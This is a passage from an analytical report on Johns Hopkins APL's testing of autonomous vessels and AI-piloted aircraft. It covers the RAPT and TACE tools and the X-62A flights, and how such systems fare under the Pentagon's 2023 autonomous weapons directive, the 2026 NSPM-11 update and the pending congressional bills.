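In November 2017 the team tested RAPT's predictions at a Navy range in Keyport, Washington. The team had completed about 123,000 simulations with 13 variables, but had time for only 24 runs on the water with an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped vehicle about 1.5 meters long. It chose five pairs of scenarios in which a small difference between the two was expected to change the vehicle's behavior.

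| Predicted difference within the pair | Result on the water |
|---|---|
| Enters a forbidden area near its first waypoint, or stays clear | As simulated |
| Gives up on its second waypoint, or heads for it and enters a forbidden area | Predicted choice, but a different route afterward |
| Finishes its survey, or leaves early to transmit data on time | Difference appeared only after the team changed the time allowed for transmitting |
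| Resumes its survey after transmitting, or goes home | Difference appeared only after the team changed the starting battery level |
| Transmits first and completes the mission, or transmits first and runs short of energy | As simulated, but bad weather allowed only one run of each |

Mullins counts all five as successes because extra simulations before the trial had shown that some of the pairs might behave differently. By a stricter count, two clearly matched, one partly matched and two needed adjustment. The mismatches arose mainly because the simulation's tidal data had almost no relation to the real currents. The vehicle's speed also differed from the simulation, but the thesis is inconsistent about whether it was faster or slower.

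The Iver2 used in the trial had no sonar for detecting obstacles, so the team marked out forbidden areas and simulated detecting them. The vehicle also ran stand-in software written by APL. In the earlier 18-variable study, the team had deliberately made such software imperfect so that there would be boundaries to find. Better software might fail less often and in ways that are harder to find.

Chance is another problem, because an undersea vehicle gradually loses track of its position. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, simulated 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely on one run, missed part of its mission on another and broke a safety rule on a third. With enough randomness, RAPT's search was no better than evenly spread trials.

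To fix this, the team stopped relying on pass-or-fail results and compared measurements such as the vehicle's closest distance to a waypoint. The boundaries found this way stayed in place even when navigation errors were so large that the vehicle consistently missed its target. This let the team distinguish poor navigation from a change in the software's decisions. People still have to choose the measurements, and RAPT cannot find a fault that does not show up in any of them.

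More testing at sea would expose errors like the one in the tidal data, which simulations based on the same data cannot reveal. APL's new test vessel, Sea++, could be used for this. APL expects it to allow faster experiments and more flexible testing at sea for its researchers and government sponsors.

### Learned controllers in a fighter jet

APL's early swarms followed formulas engineers wrote, so a tester could calculate what a vehicle would do from the information it had. A learned controller, such as a neural network trained in simulation, has no comparably simple formula to check. Mullins listed testing learning systems as future work for RAPT, but APL has worked on the problem through DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, which develops AI for aerial combat.

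APL joined the program with the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, a simulated contest between AI systems from eight teams. It has since built simulators, small live aircraft and the connections needed to run AI software on a full-size fighter, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation*. One AI beat a human pilot in all five of their simulated fights, but The Washington Times (2024) reports that it had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The score shows how well it could fight without those rules, but is little evidence of how it would have flown near a real aircraft.

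The program then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots aboard. AI systems from this program and a related Air Force one flew the jet on 12 test flights in December 2022, the Air Force Research Laboratory reports. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. The team started with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones, and only then let the jets meet nose to nose. The jets came within 2,000 feet (610 meters) of each other, according to Straight Arrow News' *AI agents go nose-to-nose with human pilots in real-world dogfight*. The agencies did not disclose who won.

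Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. This shows that engineers can revise such a system quickly, but it also means that a safe early flight is only partial evidence that the later software is safe. For weapons, the 2023 directive addresses this problem by requiring new tests after software changes.

On May 2, 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the jet while AI flew it. Johns Hopkins APL says the team had been testing for that flight since April. His ride was a strong public show of trust, but one more flight adds little to what engineers know about rare failures.

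*Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, which took part, gives more detail about what went wrong. The company acknowledges that simulation did not exactly match real flight, and that pilots found the AI too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. The pilots suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the other aircraft. Engineers built this limit into the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved on later flights.

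A separate project in 2025 took another approach to narrowing the gap between simulation and flight. According to Aerospace America, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin trained AI to evade missiles in simplified simulations with random variations before trying it on the X-62A. The reasoning is that a controller trained in many slightly different simulations should cope better with real conditions that match none of them.

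The pilots who complained about closing speed could tell that an approach was too aggressive before anyone had written a rule about it. On an uncrewed aircraft, an automatic monitor like TACE could have stepped in only if someone had already set a limit on closing speed.

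## Do APL's experiments meet the Pentagon's policy, and is that policy enough?

The swarms APL has shown publicly appear to fall outside the directive, because it excludes unarmed platforms and the published accounts mention no live weapons. The closest case, the simulated attack of 2010, took place more than two years before the directive existed. Whether APL's vehicles and methods could meet the Pentagon's rules matters mainly if the Navy arms boats like these.

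APL's descriptions of human control are mostly about missions, not the use of force. For example, its 2012 swarm design let only people set a mission's goals. The descriptions do not establish who would decide to fire a weapon, so any match between APL's methods and the directive is an inference from comparing the two.

### The same boats in three forms

Suppose the Navy sends six boats like APL's to patrol the waters around a base. The 2023 directive has a flow chart for deciding whether any weapons they carry need senior review. A "yes" to any of its four questions lets the project proceed without that review. One question covers weapons that officials have already approved or that the Pentagon intends only for semi-autonomous use. The other three cover the exemptions for supervised defense and for non-lethal force.

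| Form of the boats | Status under the 2023 directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, following intruders and reporting them | Outside the directive | No |
| Armed, with an operator choosing each target | Semi-autonomous | No, if no mode is intended for autonomous use |
| Armed, choosing targets under supervision, only to defend the patrol boats against enemy drones | Operator-supervised | No |
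| Armed, choosing targets under supervision among any vessels that enter the area | Operator-supervised | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding |

The chart doesn't cover the unarmed boats, no matter how well they hunt. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, recalls a criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military had first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The 2023 chart partly deals with this by covering modifications of existing systems. If the Navy put a gun on the patrol boats, the directive would apply from then on, but engineers would have developed the boats' existing software before it applied. Armed uncrewed boats are a real prospect. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

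If a boat loses contact with the operator who chooses its targets, APL's software continues with the tasks it already has, so whether the boat is still semi-autonomous depends on the task. A boat assigned to stop one vessel that the operator picked is still semi-autonomous, but a boat assigned to stop any vessel that crosses a line is choosing targets itself. Even in the first case, the software might follow the wrong vessel if two pass close together, so a semi-autonomous boat could attack a vessel that nobody had selected.

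The operator of a supervised boat must be able to end an engagement even if the system fails, and the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Boats that rely on one of the exemptions for supervised weapons would therefore presumably have to stop choosing targets when they lose their link to the operator. Software like APL's would need an additional rule to do this.

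The exemptions for supervised defense also cover only materiel, a word whose definition the directive takes from a separate Pentagon dictionary. An enemy drone boat is clearly materiel, but the directive does not explain how to treat a speedboat with a crew aboard.

The armed services themselves make many of the decisions about which weapons are exempt. The directive calls for a written record of each exemption, and a working group of Pentagon officials advises on doubtful cases when a service asks. Even if the boats were called prototypes, they would still need the second review before going on a real armed patrol, because that counts as fielding them.

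### Where APL's methods fit the test rules

RAPT, APL's tool for finding informative scenarios, would suit the directive's requirement for testing software changes particularly well. When engineers change a weapon's software after the first operational tests, testers must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and must identify any new operating states. Pentagon test officials can order further tests of each new state, and a swarm can have many. If each of six interchangeable boats can patrol, pursue, escort or return to base, the group has 84 possible combinations of these modes. An update that adds a fifth mode raises the number to 210. Testing that many combinations is manageable in simulation but hardly at sea, where APL's team had time for only 24 runs in its 2017 trial.

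When TACE, the watchdog system, separated the two aircraft at Edwards, it caught something like the emergent behavior that testers must look for. With six armed boats, testers would also have to check whether two boats attack the same target or one crosses another's line of fire. A watchdog could enforce a rule against crossing a line of fire, but only if it had the other boats' positions.

The directive also requires tests against adversaries who adapt. TACE allows this in principle, because people can steer the simulated vehicles and change tactics on each run, but the published trials concentrate on forbidden areas, lost links and near-collisions. An opponent could exploit the regularity that makes a swarm predictable to its operator. If the boats always head for the places they have gone longest without visiting, an enemy who works this out can wait for them to leave. False reports are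 another risk, because APL's 2012 design keeps the more recent of two conflicting records. A forged report with a later timestamp would replace a true one unless the radio network rejected it.

TACE treats a lost communications link as a violation and sends the vehicle to a safe place. That makes sense on a test range, but on a real patrol it would let anyone with a jammer send the whole swarm away. If the boats instead continued the patrol without a link, the operator could not correct them. The Navy would have to choose a middle course, such as letting the boats follow intruders but not fire, and then test it.

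The number of vehicles one person can supervise is harder still to judge from APL's work. Three people shared ten vehicles in 2011, and one person handled two aircraft in 2012, but neither trial involved decisions to use force. Suppose each armed boat needs a decision every three minutes and each decision takes the operator 30 seconds. Six boats would take up all of the operator's time, and with a seventh the operator would have to hurry or let decisions wait. The practical limit would be lower because real requests come in bursts.

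The directive sets no maximum number of vehicles per operator. Its rules on training and clear displays are relevant, but they would not stop a commander from giving one person too many boats. The pressure to do so is strong because uncrewed vehicles can still require many people. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people.

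### How much judgment is appropriate?

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the risks. One of its main complaints is that the text does not define an "appropriate" level of human judgment or identify who decides it. It also objects that top officials can waive the senior review, and that weapons that target people can pass it.

The Pentagon has a clear case for flexible wording because operators have more time to decide in some situations than in others. A sailor who had to approve every shot from a Phalanx might be too slow to stop a volley of missiles, while an operator watching an unknown boat approach at walking pace has time to look again, call it on the radio and ask a superior.

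But this argument supports different rules for different weapons, rather than no minimum at all. Even Human Rights Watch accepts that an exception for defense against sudden attacks on equipment may be legitimate. It wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any weapon that by its nature works without "meaningful human control". The first ban would be fairly easy to apply, but the second would be harder because Just Security considers "meaningful human control" as ambiguous as the Pentagon's wording.

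The two sides also disagree about the word "control", which the 2023 revision removed in several places. At a briefing for civil society groups that January, a Pentagon official said the word had raised questions about its meaning and how it differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch replies that control covers both the decision and the physical ability to carry it out. The distinction matters in practice for a swarm, because a commander may use excellent judgment in sending out six boats and still have no way to stop one of them an hour later.

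The group also fears that the 2023 definition of an "unintended engagement" covers attacks on the wrong target but not unintended harm around the right one. This objection is weaker, because the full definition expressly includes unacceptable collateral damage.

Little public evidence shows how the senior review works in practice. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019, more than six years after the 2012 directive took effect, that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". It may be that no weapon outside the exemptions had reached formal development, or the services may have read the exemptions generously. Asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons.

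Defending the policy that year, the Department of Defense emphasized that senior review is in addition to the testing and oversight that every weapon receives. That is true, but it does not show that the services correctly decide which weapons need senior review. Since the fiscal 2026 defense act, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of waivers. This rule makes it harder to skip a review unnoticed, but it does not require the Pentagon to tell the public.

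### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House memorandum of June 5, 2026, NSPM-11, set a deadline of about September 3 for the update and ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so outsiders cannot tell what it has changed or whether it has finished.

The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That could be a weaker requirement than the one for operator-supervised weapons. The Pentagon might call the boats controllable even if an operator could correct their software only after they returned from patrol, too late to stop a mistaken attack. The memorandum also gave the defense and intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard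 methods for testing AI. These methods could affect tools like TACE and RAPT more directly than a new definition would.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He was worried that a rushed update would weaken testing and lead to attacks on US troops, allies or civilians. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack to get the host country to restrict or close American bases. His six questions covered protection against friendly fire and manipulation, what allies had been told, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. He asked for answers by June 26. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported the following week that he had not heard back.

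A defense official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This description of the 2023 text is wrong, or at least very loose, and makes the policy sound stricter than it is.

Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less alarmed and saw more continuity than change in the memorandum, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a proper overhaul. He warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

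### What Congress may require

A directive is only a department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by putting the human role in decisions on the use of force into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee moved in that direction on June 10 with its draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the senior review into law and require weapons to have:

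- supervision by human operators, with enough data to monitor the system
- a way to intervene in or end an engagement
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets

The last of these would be hard for APL's methods to meet, because TACE records a vehicle's actions more readily than the reasons for them. It is unclear how the rule on intervention would apply to weapons that operate beyond radio range. A strict reading would exclude the missile in Horowitz's example, which nobody can overrule after launch, but under a looser reading, a timer that ends the search after ten minutes might be enough.

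The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This would be valuable for swarms because a near miss between two boats can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, and APL's press releases do not report such events. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected against adaptive adversaries, but the same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

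The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead extend the directive to AI that plans operations, develops targets or recommends attacks, even if a person makes the final decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organization, called this a "big change". The House version could cover an unarmed patrol if the boats' software ranked intruders for another ship to attack.

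Neither bill had become law by mid-September. POGO, a nonprofit that scrutinizes government, reported on September 18 that the House had passed its bill 216 to 212 and that a vote to bring the Senate bill to the floor had failed. Negotiators from the two chambers were preparing to work out a common text.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganizing to use far more of these vehicles. On September 30 Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and that the choice of commander should reach the president by January 7. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does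 not act. The 2023 directive would bind the command like any other combatant command, so its commander could not use a swarm in ways the swarm's approval did not cover. But a command set up to field drones quickly and cheaply would have good reason to want broad approvals.

### Would swarm software count as a weapon?

CSIS wants the Pentagon to count coordinating software as an autonomous weapon in its own right. It argues from the directive's definition, which depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. In a large drone force, one program may combine the sensor data, choose the targets and assign a drone to each, so officials who examine only the drones would miss the software that chooses the targets. The proposed definition would cover any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

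Whether APL's software counts as an autonomous weapon under this definition would depend on its task. A program that divides a search among unarmed boats would not count, because it does not engage any targets. If an operator picks a target and the program chooses which armed boat should attack it, a person has still selected the target. If the program also picks the target, it would be an autonomous weapon, even though the code might be the same except for one added permission.

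CSIS also describes the scope more broadly, as covering any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include the unarmed search, since a report of a boat's position may lead to an attack on it. It could also include route planners and radio software. The narrower version is more workable, because under the broader one senior officials would have to review so many programs that they could give little time to any of them.

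Even that version is awkward for swarms in which no single program is in charge. With potential fields, each boat runs its own copy of the software and responds to the others. Six copies sharing information might send three boats after the same vessel, even if one copy alone never would. Reviewers would have to examine the whole group at the size the Navy means to use. If they approved a swarm of six, the Navy could later send out 30 boats with the same code, and the 2023 directive does not list the number of vehicles among the changes that call for a new review.
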